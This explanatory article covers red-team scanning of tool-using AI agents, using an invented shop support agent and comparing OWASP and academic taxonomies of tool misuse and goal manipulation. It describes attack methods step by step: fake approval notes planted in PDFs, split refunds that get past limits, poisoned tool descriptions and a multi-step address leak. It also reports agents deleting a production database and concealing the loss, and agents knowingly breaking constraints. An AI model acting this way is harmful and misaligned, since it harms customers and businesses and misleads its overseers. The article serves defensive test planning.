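# Tool misuse and goal manipulation in AI agents: attack categories and how to choose what a red-team scan covers

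## Tool-using agents and what a red-team scan does

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can act by calling tools. A tool is a function that other software runs, such as a database lookup, a payment or an outgoing email. A tool call is the agent's request to run a tool with chosen arguments. In tool misuse, an attacker gets an agent to use a permitted tool in a harmful or unintended way. In goal manipulation, the attacker changes the objective or plan that the agent pursues. A red-team scan automatically runs simulated attacks on an agent, then scores and reports the results by attack category, or named class of attack. No scan can try every attack, so someone has to choose which categories it covers and how many tests each one gets.

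Much of the red-teaming method comes from testing chatbots, where the worst outcome is usually bad text. When an agent fails, it takes a harmful action. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that a filter can catch a harmful sentence but can't undo a sent email or a cleared payment. They add that harm can build up over a chain of tool calls, and that an agent's actions change the files and databases it will read next.

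### The agent loop

Li and colleagues divide an agent into a language model that reasons and plans, modules that receive input, modules that act through tools, and a memory that lasts across interactions. An ordinary program connects these parts and runs the model repeatedly until the task ends.

Take an online shop with a support agent. The agent reads customers' tickets and any attachments, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to $200, sends email and keeps notes between sessions. (The shop is invented, and so is every figure given for it, including the $200.) A customer writes that a $45 kettle arrived broken and attaches a PDF of the receipt. Roughly this happens:

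1. The program assembles one long text, the context. It holds the shop's instructions, descriptions of the tools, the agent's saved notes, the ticket and the text of the PDF.
2. The model reads the context and picks a next step, here the order lookup.
3. It fills in the arguments, in this case the order number on the receipt, and outputs the tool call as text.
4. The program runs the lookup. The model itself never touches the database.
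5. The program adds the result to the context and the model reads the whole thing again. It now has a matching $45 order in front of it, so it calls the refund tool, and on the next pass the email tool.
6. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the program hits a limit on steps.

Step 4 matters for security. If the refund function's own code rejects anything above $200, no wording in a ticket can get a $500 refund in a single call. If the limit is only a sentence in the shop's instructions, it is just more text in the context, which the model may or may not follow. Neither kind of limit stops a $180 refund that the customer has no right to.

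### Why text in a ticket can steer an action

The shop trusts its own instructions and has no reason to trust a stranger's PDF, but the model receives both in the same form. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that sources with different levels of trust are combined into a single sequence of tokens (the short chunks of text that a model processes), and the same network layers process the whole sequence.

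Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the field's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. The model only predicts the next token, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. Developers can put tags around untrusted text or train the model to give trusted instructions priority. Both measures help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), neither is a hard security boundary.

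Prompt injection attacks exploit this gap by placing instructions in the model's input. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the agent reads while doing its task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical indirect case as having three parties: a user with a legitimate request, the agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. At the shop, an honest customer might forward a fake delivery notice and ask where the parcel is. The agent would then read the notice and follow the scammer's instructions in it.

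*AgentSys* (2026) explains that indirect injection can do more damage because a harmless user can trigger it, the agent often has powerful tools, and the attacker can plant the same text in many documents and wait. The text doesn't have to be a command. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats injected instructions as the most familiar case of a wider problem, in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for another part of its context. A planted line that looks like a record from the shop's own system might be enough to mislead the model.

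The direct and indirect kinds overlap a little in the shop's agent, because a customer who uploads a doctored receipt is both the user and the author of the hidden text. For planning tests, it is more useful to ask which channel carried the text.

A typical attack may still fail. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempts, with at least one success against every model. With that many attempts, one success doesn't show that a model is easy to hijack, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed. But since none resisted every attack, the results fit David C's advice to plan for the worst case, in which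 an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the shop, that would mean a stranger who can issue $200 refunds and send email from the shop's address.

### One attack in four terms

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a $180 coffee machine that works, though the return period has ended. He opens an ordinary ticket and attaches a PDF receipt, to which he has added a fake note from the shop's returns department stating that the order qualifies for a refund. The agent reads the PDF, treats the note as genuine and pays him $180.

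| Term | Meaning | In this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goal | The specific bad outcome that one test tries to bring about | A $180 refund on an order that does not qualify |
| Attack technique | The method for reaching the goal | Impersonating the returns department |
| Entry point | The channel through which attacker text reaches the agent | A document, the PDF |
| Attack category | A named class of attacks, for planning tests and reporting results | Tool misuse |

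It is useful to distinguish these because a scan can vary one widely while keeping the others the same. The customer could seek the same $180 through gradual persuasion over a dozen messages, which would change the technique and the entry point but not the goal or the category. Or he could keep the PDF and the impersonation but have the fake note assign the agent a new task, such as collecting other customers' addresses and emailing them to him. The agent would then be working on that task instead of the ticket, so the category would be goal manipulation.

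Tool misuse and goal manipulation often overlap, since a changed goal tends to show up as a misused tool, and the labels vary between products. Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, the documentation of a toolkit for building and testing agents, lists a refund over the allowed limit under "excessive agency", but lists splitting a request to get around a limit under "business rule violation". A security team that compares two reports by category name alone could easily compare different things.

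### From target profile to report

A scan starts from a target profile, which describes the agent's purpose, tools, data, users and permissions. The shop's profile would record, for example, that the agent can move money and that strangers can send it files. People or software use the profile to write attack goals, such as getting the undeserved $180 refund. The scanner then combines each goal with one or more techniques and entry points and runs the resulting attacks, preferably against a copy of the agent with fake customers and fake money. A judge, which can be a rule, a program or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. The scanner then reports success rates by category, and a good scanner also includes the full record of the attacks that worked.

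Existing products follow this plan with variations. Strands Agents' toolkit can run every test case against every attack strategy. A language model then judges the whole conversation and the trace of tool calls. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent similarly scans, evaluates and reports, according to its documentation, and its agent-specific tests check tool outputs as well as generated text.

The judge has to check the agent's tool calls because the harm is an action. An agent can pay a refund and then write a polite refusal, or announce a refund it never issued. A judge that reads only the final message gets both cases wrong. Finding attack text in the context isn't enough either. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* separates the presence of an injection from the success of an attack, which requires the model to follow the injected instruction instead of the user's task. In the coffee-machine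 test, the doctored PDF is present in every run, but the attack succeeds only in runs where the agent pays the refund.

### Counting successes

The headline number in most reports is the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{successful attacks}}{\text{valid attack attempts}}$$

An attempt is valid if the attack reached a working agent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop's scan has ten attack goals and tries each one ten times, starting a fresh conversation for each attempt. The test database is down in 4 of the 100 conversations, which leaves 96 valid attempts. Twelve of them end in the bad outcome, so the rate by attempt is 12/96, or 12.5%. Nine of those twelve are for the $180 refund, and the other three are for one other goal. If a goal counts as lost when any attempt on it works, the rate by goal is 2/10, or 20%. Both rates are correct, but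 neither is much use to a reader who doesn't know what counted as one attempt.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repetition alone can raise an attack's measured success rate. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 98% when $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. The 392 comes from a published comparison that judged one method more effective than another by comparing the best of 392 responses under the first with a single response under the second. The researchers also sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 requests from an existing test set, 50 times each, with no attack technique and at a setting that makes the model's output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

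Repeated tries therefore raise the count of broken goals, but they add much less to what a scan covers because tries at the same goal are not independent tests of the agent. All ten refund attempts target the same tool and the same order, and probably the same weakness. They give a decent estimate of $p$ for that goal but no information on whether the agent would email out someone's address.

Real results cluster in this way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), a model now one version old, includes a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. With the extra safeguards off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded. Those 29 successes fell in 10 scenarios, compared with about 26 if they had been spread at random.

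CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) gives an older example, from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks aimed at five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all of them would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so some must have had little or no chance on any attempt.

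Repeating an attack is still useful for measuring how reliably it works. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes running each unique attack several times, with no chat history, and calculating a separate success rate for each. But for estimating how many ways the agent can fail, the shop's sample size is much closer to ten than to a hundred.

Changing the wording does not fix this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model separately on each collection, then tried new attacks on 40 tasks where they already knew it was weak. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the other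 version failed on 11. Forty tasks is a small test, though the pattern held in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute it at least partly to tools that find one trick and then keep rewording it.

Even a carefully measured success rate counts every success equally. CAISI's 57% is an average over five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying out a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. In the shop's report, an unwanted apology email and a $180 refund would each count as one success.

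## How security frameworks define the two categories

The best-known definitions of tool misuse and goal manipulation come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community that publishes free guidance on software security. Its "Top 10" lists of risks are a common baseline for company security programmes, according to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. OWASP has two lists for agents, and the definitions of both categories differ slightly between them. Some researchers outside OWASP use the same terms for other things.

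### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a catalogue of threats, written for people who build and defend agents. The first version, from February 2025, had 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15. Version 1.1 added two more in December.

T2, Tool Misuse, covers attacks that use deceptive prompts or commands to make an agent abuse its tools while "operating within authorized permissions". In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker tricks a booking agent into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The agent is allowed to reserve seats, and the attacker doesn't break into anything.

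T6, Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation, covers attacks that redirect an agent's objectives or reasoning. OWASP relates it to prompt injection but argues that it goes further, because a planted objective can shift what the agent works towards over a long stretch of reasoning. In one example, an attacker keeps adding small sub-goals until the agent drifts from its task. In another, the attacker traps the agent in endless self-analysis. This second example fits the category awkwardly, since the paralysed agent has no new goal.

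T2 and T6 overlap by OWASP's own account. Under T2, OWASP includes "agent hijacking", in which an agent takes in manipulated data and then acts in unintended ways. It also lists agent hijacking as a common approach under T6 and refers the reader back to T2. In one T2 scenario, an attacker changes the agent's goal so that it runs a malicious command. In one T6 scenario, an attacker tells a chatbot to drop its instructions and send unauthorised emails. Each scenario could fit almost as well under the other category.

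In December 2025, OWASP also released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Its entries carry the prefix ASI, after OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative. Goal manipulation became ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, and tool misuse became ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, quotes OWASP's definition of ASI01 as attackers manipulating "an agent's objectives, task selection, or decision pathways". This definition is broad enough to include attacks that change an agent's decision pathway without changing its objective.

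OWASP (2025) also used a different name for the entry, "Agent Behavior Hijacking", in the press release for the list. The two names suggest rather different tests, because a tester can see behaviour in a log but has to infer a goal.

| Top 10 entry | What it covers | Nearest threats in the longer list |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or plans | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation |
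| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | T2 Tool Misuse; T4 Resource Overload |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or authority it should not have | T3 Privilege Compromise; T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation; T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Someone has tampered with a third-party tool, prompt, model or agent | T17 Supply Chain Compromise |
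| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | T11 Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and Code Attacks |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or context steers later behaviour | T1 Memory Poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning; T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse |
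| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent too much | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop; T15 Human Manipulation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or drifting agent acts outside its purpose | T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors; T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems |

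T8, Repudiation and Untraceability, concerns missing logs and has no obvious counterpart among the ten. The other pairings are rough. For instance, *OWASP ASI02*, from the software vendor Galileo, ties ASI02 to T16 as well as to T2 and T4. T4 belongs there because an attacker can make an agent call a paid service repeatedly.

Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the list, defines each of its ten entries in one sentence in *Agentic Security*. He names stolen data, manipulated outputs and hijacked workflows as the harms of ASI01, and the same three plus unsafe operations as the harms of ASI02. An incident that ended in any of the three shared harms could therefore belong under either entry.

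### Three meanings of "tool misuse"

Unlike T2, ASI02 apparently doesn't require an attacker. Microsoft lists ambiguous instructions, which an honest user can give, among the causes of ASI02, alongside unsafe combinations of tools and manipulated tool outputs. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* gives a similar set: ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs.

*OWASP ASI02*, a guide to the entry by the security vendor Adversa AI, opens with an accident. In December 2025, a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and the assistant deleted everything on the D: drive. In Sotiropoulos's own example, however, an attacker exploits a tool that already accepts vague requests, such as cleaning up old items. The attacker's input gets the agent to treat valid records as old.

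Li and colleagues use "tool misuse" in yet another way. They sort safety benchmarks by ten kinds of risk, and R3, Tool Misuse and Unsafe Actions, covers errors in carrying out a reasonable plan. The agent might email the wrong person, delete files as a side effect, or make an irreversible payment without asking anyone. They cite ToolEmu, a 2024 test suite in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time.

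Harm that starts with an attacker mostly goes elsewhere in their scheme, because they classify by root cause. Instructions hidden in a document fall under R2, Indirect Prompt Injection, and a harmful request from the user falls under R1, Direct Misuse. T2 and R3 thus share a name and hardly any cases. Three wrong refunds at the invented shop show the difference:

| What happens | T2 | ASI02 | R3 |
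|---|---|---|---|
| A fake note in a PDF leads the agent to refund $180 for the coffee machine | Yes | Yes | No |
| A customer vaguely asks the agent to "sort out" some recent orders, and it refunds all of them | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent miscopies an order number and refunds a stranger | No | Unclear | Yes |

The coffee machine case doesn't fit neatly even into Li and colleagues' categories. R2 is the closest, since the false text arrived in a document, but they define R2 as an attack that happens without the user's knowledge, and here the user wrote the fake note himself.

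A buyer who reads that a product "tests for tool misuse" should ask which of these the vendor means. Simulated attacks test for T2. To find R3 failures, a tester has to give the agent ordinary requests, including some vague ones, and then check what it did to the database.

### Goal manipulation without a manipulator

The word "goal" causes similar trouble. Li and colleagues' R4 is Goal Misalignment and Specification Gaming. Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an instruction while violating its intent. Suppose the shop tells its agent to keep customers satisfied, and the agent starts refunding anyone who complains. Nobody has planted instructions, and the agent is still pursuing the shop's objective, but the shop wrote a bad objective or left out limits that a human employee would have understood.

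R4 also includes cases where an agent knowingly breaks a constraint. Li and colleagues cite ODCV-Bench, a benchmark that puts agents under pressure to hit a performance target. In these tests, some frontier models recognised that they were breaking a constraint and continued.

T6 and ASI01 cover an outsider replacing or altering the agent's objective, while R4 covers the agent pursuing its original objective in an unacceptable way. They need different tests. For T6, a tester plants text and checks whether the agent switches tasks. For R4, the tester uses no attack text, but sets a target that conflicts with a rule and checks which one the agent follows. An agent that ignores every planted instruction might still fail the R4 test, for example by refunding everyone to keep its satisfaction score high.

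Li and colleagues separate both categories from R8, Autonomy and Control Risks, which includes agents whose objective differs from the intended one and that hide the difference from the people overseeing them. OWASP puts misaligned and deceptive behaviour together in T7, but its account of T7 contradicts itself. The summary table describes strategies that agents develop "without direct malicious input", while the longer description a few pages later begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. Whether or not a finding involves an attacker, it could be included in T7 under one passage and excluded under the other.

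### Where the neighbouring categories begin

Excessive agency is the easiest to separate because it is a condition of the deployment and can exist even when nothing goes wrong. The agent has more tools, more permissions or more freedom to act without approval than its job requires. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) reports that excessive agency was entry LLM06 in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications and is LLM03 in the new edition. The shop's agent would have excessive agency if it could delete orders, which it never needs to do. Removing that tool would fix the problem, but the agent needs its refund tool, which someone could still misuse.

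OWASP says that excessive agency only partly covers tool misuse (T2), since agents also keep memory between sessions and hand work to other agents. Product labels are looser: in the Strands Agents toolkit, a refund above the allowed limit is classed as excessive agency, so the term there refers to an outcome.

Tool misuse stays within the agent's permissions, while privilege abuse (T3 and ASI03) exceeds them. The $180 refund is tool misuse because the agent was allowed to issue it. If the agent instead found a manager's login in an old note and used it to refund an order above its $200 limit, that would be privilege abuse, because nobody meant to give it that authority. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI03, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site that stores code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent, and an attacker gets that agent to delete a private repository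 or make it public.

The line between tool misuse and privilege abuse depends on whose permissions count. The customer has no authority to issue refunds, so even the $180 refund is an example of what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a program with more authority than they have into using that authority for them. OWASP discusses confused deputies under identity and authorisation. If "permitted" meant permitted to the customer, nearly every case of tool misuse would count as privilege abuse. T2 avoids this by using the agent's permissions.

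Memory poisoning (T1 and ASI06) refers to where the false content is stored, so it can accompany either category. In OWASP's example, an attacker plants incorrect refund policies in memory that several customer-service agents share. If the shop's agent saved a false note about the length of the returns period and paid undeserved refunds for weeks, memory would be the entry point and tool misuse the result. The shop would need to identify both so that it could add up its losses from the refunds and delete the false note.

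Rogue agents (T13 and ASI10) are harder to define. A hijacked agent follows an instruction that someone planted, perhaps for a single task. Sotiropoulos describes a rogue agent as one that departs from its intended purpose through repeated injections, gradual drift or a compromised component, and that may evade monitoring or set its own tasks. Since repeated injections can be a cause, a hijacked agent could presumably count as rogue if the hijack lasts long enough, but he gives no threshold. For planning tests, it seems sensible to reserve the term "goal manipulation" for cases where a tester can identify the text that changed the goal.

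### A test with two questions

Two questions sort most findings well enough to plan a scan:

1. Did the agent's objective change?
2. Did the agent use a permitted tool harmfully?

Here are four cases from the shop, all invented.

| Case | Objective changed? | Permitted tool used harmfully? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses a manager's login to refund an order above its limit | No | No, the authority was not the agent's | Neither (privilege abuse) |
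| The agent believes the fake returns note and refunds $180 | No | Yes | Tool misuse |
| A forwarded delivery notice contains hidden text, and the agent advertises a rival shop in its reply without calling a tool | Yes | No | Goal manipulation |
| A PDF assigns a new task, and the agent collects customers' addresses and emails them to the attacker | Yes | Yes | Both |

A finding labeled "neither" belongs in another category and can still be a security problem. The manager's login may be the most serious of the four.

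Comparing the record of tool calls with the shop's rules usually answers the second question. The first is harder because logs don't record an agent's objective. One way to check is to suppose that the attacker's claims were true. If the returns department really had approved the coffee machine, the refund would have been the right way to close the ticket, so the agent's objective hasn't changed and it was only wrong about the facts. But no fact about the order would make emailing out other customers' addresses a way to close the ticket, so an agent that does this has taken on a different objective.

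This check defines goal hijacking more narrowly than OWASP does. The fake returns note alters the agent's "decision pathways", so the coffee machine example could also count as a goal hijack under ASI01. On that reading, ASI01 covers almost any attack that works by feeding text to an agent, so it is little use for dividing up a scan. The narrower definition is hard to apply to OWASP's drifting agent, because each added sub-goal looks like a sensible part of the task and there is no single moment at which the objective changes.

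The Freysa case shows that an attack's category can depend on how the definitions are read. Freysa was an agent in a public game in 2024. It controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had one rule, never to approve an outgoing transfer. Players paid for each attempt to persuade it to approve one, and the first 481 attempts failed. The next player presented the conversation as a new administrative session and convinced the agent that its approval function was for incoming money, so it approved a transfer of about $47,000. An entry proposed in May 2026 for OWASP's table of incidents, *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, labels the case ASI01 (goal hijack) and ASI09 (human-agent trust exploitation), but not ASI02 (tool misuse).

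By the two questions, the attack looks more like tool misuse. The agent's objective was still to guard the pot, but the player had changed the agent's understanding of what one tool did. The fake administrative session could fairly be called an attempt to replace the agent's instructions, and so its objective. Still, leaving out ASI02 altogether is odd, because the attack depended on the agent misunderstanding a function.

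### An accident with four labels

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live production database without any attacker being involved. It then produced false results that concealed the loss.

People at OWASP have put this incident under three headings. An earlier version of *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents* lists it under T7, as deceptive behaviour. The December 2025 version of the longer list puts it under supply chain attacks, although none of the causes given there involves anyone tampering with a component. Those causes are poor separation between test and production systems, tools without a sandbox (an isolated place to run them) and unvalidated prompts. The same month, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) used the incident as its example of ASI10, Rogue Agents. Li and colleagues' definitions would give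 a fourth label, R3, since deleting data during a legitimate task is one of their standard examples of it.

Each label describes a different part of the incident: the concealment, the weak engineering around the agent, the agent's independence, or the deletion itself. The two questions help only partly. The agent plainly used a tool harmfully, and it had the access to do so, but whether its objective changed depends on the account. According to OWASP's catalogue, the agent hallucinated a fake database and deleted the real one, which sounds like a serious mistake made while pursuing the original task. According to Sotiropoulos's slides, it invented a maintenance task and carried it out, which sounds like a new objective, though no one had manipulated the agent.

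It therefore makes sense to record separately whether anyone caused the outcome on purpose. Without that note, a team might respond to the Replit deletion by filtering inputs for malicious instructions, even though none were involved. Separate databases and an approval step before deletion would have helped. A scan that only simulates attacks could also miss the problem, because ordinary work triggered it.

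Smaller accidents are also classified inconsistently. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, misunderstood file instructions and wiped a user's directory. OWASP's incident table lists this under T11, code execution. Adversa AI's leading example of ASI02 is a nearly identical event from December, when Google's assistant deleted a drive.

### Sorting by cause, entry point or effect

Much of this disagreement comes from the frameworks sorting by different things.

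| Framework | What a category describes | Cause, entry point or effect? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's T1 to T17 | The part of the agent under attack, the method or the harm | Mixed |
| OWASP's ASI01 to ASI10 | The same mixture: supply chain is a way in, cascading failure is a result | Mixed |
| Li and colleagues' ten risks | Where the failure began, at least for tool-related harm | Mostly cause |
| NIST's "agent hijacking", as OWASP describes it | Manipulated data goes in and an unintended action comes out | Entry point, then effect |
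| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems | The attacker's tactics and techniques | Cause (the attacker's method) |
| MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method that OWASP recommends considering | The layer of the system where a threat arises | None of these; it sorts by location |

The choice of how to sort attacks can change the counts in a scan report. In the shop's invented scan, 12 of 96 valid attempts succeeded, nine on the $180 refund and three on one other goal. Suppose the other goal was emailing out customers' addresses, and all twelve attacks arrived in a PDF. A report that sorts by effect counts twelve cases of tool misuse and none of goal manipulation, because every attack ended in a harmful tool call. A report that sorts by whether the agent's objective changed counts nine cases of tool misuse and three of goal manipulation. A report that sorts by entry point counts twelve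 indirect prompt injections and nothing in either category.

All three reports describe the same twelve conversations. A manager comparing last year's effect-based report with this year's objective-based one would see tool misuse fall by a quarter and a new goal-manipulation problem appear, even though the agent had not changed.

OWASP has classified the same real incident in two ways. In July 2025 an attacker slipped a destructive instruction into the code repository behind Amazon Q, a coding assistant. Amazon unknowingly shipped it to users, but it didn't work as intended. In December Sotiropoulos and colleagues cited the case as an example of tool misuse, while OWASP put it under supply chain attacks in the longer list it updated to go with the new Top 10. Both classifications are defensible because the attacker tampered with a component in order to make the agent use its tools destructively.

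One answer is to give each incident several labels, and OWASP's incident table increasingly does this. EchoLeak, an attack that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data after a single email, was first labeled only T6. By May 2026 it was labeled ASI01, ASI02 and ASI06. A 2025 weakness in OpenAI's browsing agent, Operator, went from three labels to seven of the ten. Seven labels are little help in deciding what to test, and a tally by category would count that one incident seven times.

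*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) argues that sorting attacks by any one dimension can hide the path an attack takes. For example, an attack may enter through a tool, stay in memory and later cause an unauthorised action. The paper reviews 66 studies and describes each threat by four attributes: the parts of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent system in which researchers have tested it. Each attribute can have several values. For the address theft at the shop, the affected parts would include the agent's reasoning and its email tool, the boundary would be between the agent and an outside document, and the violated property would be confidentiality.

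This scheme is more useful than a list of category codes because each value is the answer to a specific question. However, it doesn't record the order of events or what caused what, so it can't by itself show whether a changed goal led to the harmful tool call. A scan report could add a field for each. Readers could then regroup the findings under OWASP's names or Li and colleagues' without rerunning the scan.

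### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 existing security frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats to systems in which several agents work together. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest overall coverage, at 65.3%, and also led for the design phase of a project. A generative AI toolkit from the CDAO, the US Defense Department's digital and AI office, led for development and operation. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

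The list of threats came largely from a language model. The researchers first compiled an 86-chapter description of how agent systems work, then prompted a model to reason like an attacker about each component. This produced about 1,700 candidate threats. One certified specialist in agent systems reviewed the results, and the team organised them into 193 main items in nine categories. The categories cover agent-tool coupling, injected instructions, poisoned memory, leaked data, doubts about who or what produced a message, abuse of trust, unpredictable behaviour (non-determinism), gaps in monitoring and timing, and workflow design.

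Tool misuse fits under agent-tool coupling, where an attacker who controls the model's decisions can use its tools without exploiting any flaw in their code. Goal manipulation has no category of its own, so even a perfect definition of it would add little to a framework's scores.

Each framework received a score on a three-point scale for every item, and Nguyen and colleagues expected an average of at least 2. Across all 16 frameworks, non-determinism and data leakage had the lowest averages, at 1.231 and 1.340. They also report that no framework covered a majority of any single category, which seems inconsistent with the leading framework's result of 65.3%.

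The likely explanation is arithmetic. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as those averages suggest, 65.3% is what you get by dividing an average score of 1.96 by the maximum of 3. But a framework that ignored all 193 threats would still average 1, or 33%. Measured from that floor, the leader's coverage is

$$\frac{1.96-1}{3-1} = 48\%$$

which is just under half and consistent with the other finding. On this reading OWASP's lead may well be real, but "65.3% coverage" makes it sound as if about two-thirds of the threats have an answer.

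How the team built the list also affects the ranking. The team prompted the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for single AI models, to avoid repeating what NIST's publications cover. This put any NIST document among the 16 at a disadvantage, because the list left out much of what it covers well. The count of 193 also depends on how finely the threats are split. Under agent-tool coupling, for example, two items describe editor suggestions that run tools without showing the user.

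Many of the items concern approval screens and hand-offs between agents. One describes a screen that shows "Update customer record" for a person to approve while the agent directly changes a production database. The shop could skip much of the list because it has a single agent, which pays refunds of up to $200 without approval. A framework's average over all 193 items is therefore a poor guide to how useful the framework would be to the shop.

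## How tool misuse attacks work and how often they succeed

The simplest tool misuse is a single wrong call, such as the $180 refund for a working coffee machine. Misuse is harder to see when the agent calls the right tool with one wrong argument, or makes a series of calls that are a problem only in combination. Researchers have measured attack success rates from about 10% to over 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and how the researchers chose the attacks.

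### Where an attacker can bend a tool call

The model picks a tool by comparing the task with each tool's description. An attacker can add text that makes the wrong tool look like the natural next step. In the coffee machine ticket, the agent should have emailed the customer to decline the request, but it called the refund tool instead. This kind of tool misuse is among the easiest to spot because the log contains a call that nothing in the order record supports.

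Altered arguments are harder to detect because the agent calls the same tools as it would for an honest ticket. Suppose the $45 kettle really did arrive broken, but a fake price correction in the PDF leads the agent to refund $145. (Like the shop's other figures, the $145 is invented.) The attacker could also change the recipient, so that a confirmation email goes to a stranger, or the scope, so that the agent looks up a month of orders instead of one. Only comparing the values with the order record reveals the change. Even then, a wrong value doesn't prove an attack, because Li and colleagues describe wrong arguments as the most common failure when an agent carries out a reasonable plan.

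The order of calls matters because some frameworks let the model request several calls at once, and the program runs them all before the model sees any result. If an urgent message gets the shop's agent to request the order lookup and the refund together, the refund goes through before the agent can see that the return period has ended. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, often saw agents carry out a harmful call and then refuse to do it, and they suspect this kind of batching is the cause. The timestamps reveal it because the refund comes before the lookup result.

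Attackers can also exploit repeated calls. The $200 limit in the shop's refund code applies to each call, so three calls for $200, $200 and $100 would pay out $500 unless the code also checks a running total for each order. The log would show a cluster of refunds on one order, but each refund would look normal on its own.

Finally, an attacker can change what the agent reads about a tool. Whoever writes a tool also writes its description, which is generally the model's only source for what the tool does. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between descriptions that exaggerate a tool's abilities, those that lead the agent to treat an ordinary result as an approval, and those that present risky settings as normal.

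A tool's output can carry an attack even when the tool itself has not been compromised. If a customer types a fake approval into the delivery-instructions box at checkout, the order lookup will later return it as part of a record from the shop's own database. The tool calls an agent makes in response may look routine, so the shop can trace the attack only if it logs tool descriptions and results as well as calls.

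Some test tools don't even record the calls. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) reports that PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, can capture and score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall, but doesn't natively observe whether the agent called any tools. PyRIT would catch only those traces described above that the agent mentioned in its reply.

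### How permitted calls add up to a leak

Suppose the shop's agent can look up any order, because customers lose their order numbers, and can email any address, because customers write from new ones. An attacker wants other customers' names and home addresses. The attack might go like this:

1. He opens a ticket and attaches a PDF that looks like a carrier's report of six misdelivered parcels. He has guessed the six order numbers by counting up from his own.
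2. The agent reads the PDF. Reading attachments is part of its job.
3. It looks up the six orders, and each lookup returns a name and an address.
4. It saves a summary to its notes, as it does for any ticket that might take several days.
5. It emails the summary to the "carrier", at an address given in the PDF.

If a real carrier had needed the addresses to redeliver the parcels, sending them would have been a reasonable way to close the ticket. So the agent's objective hasn't changed, and this is tool misuse rather than goal manipulation.

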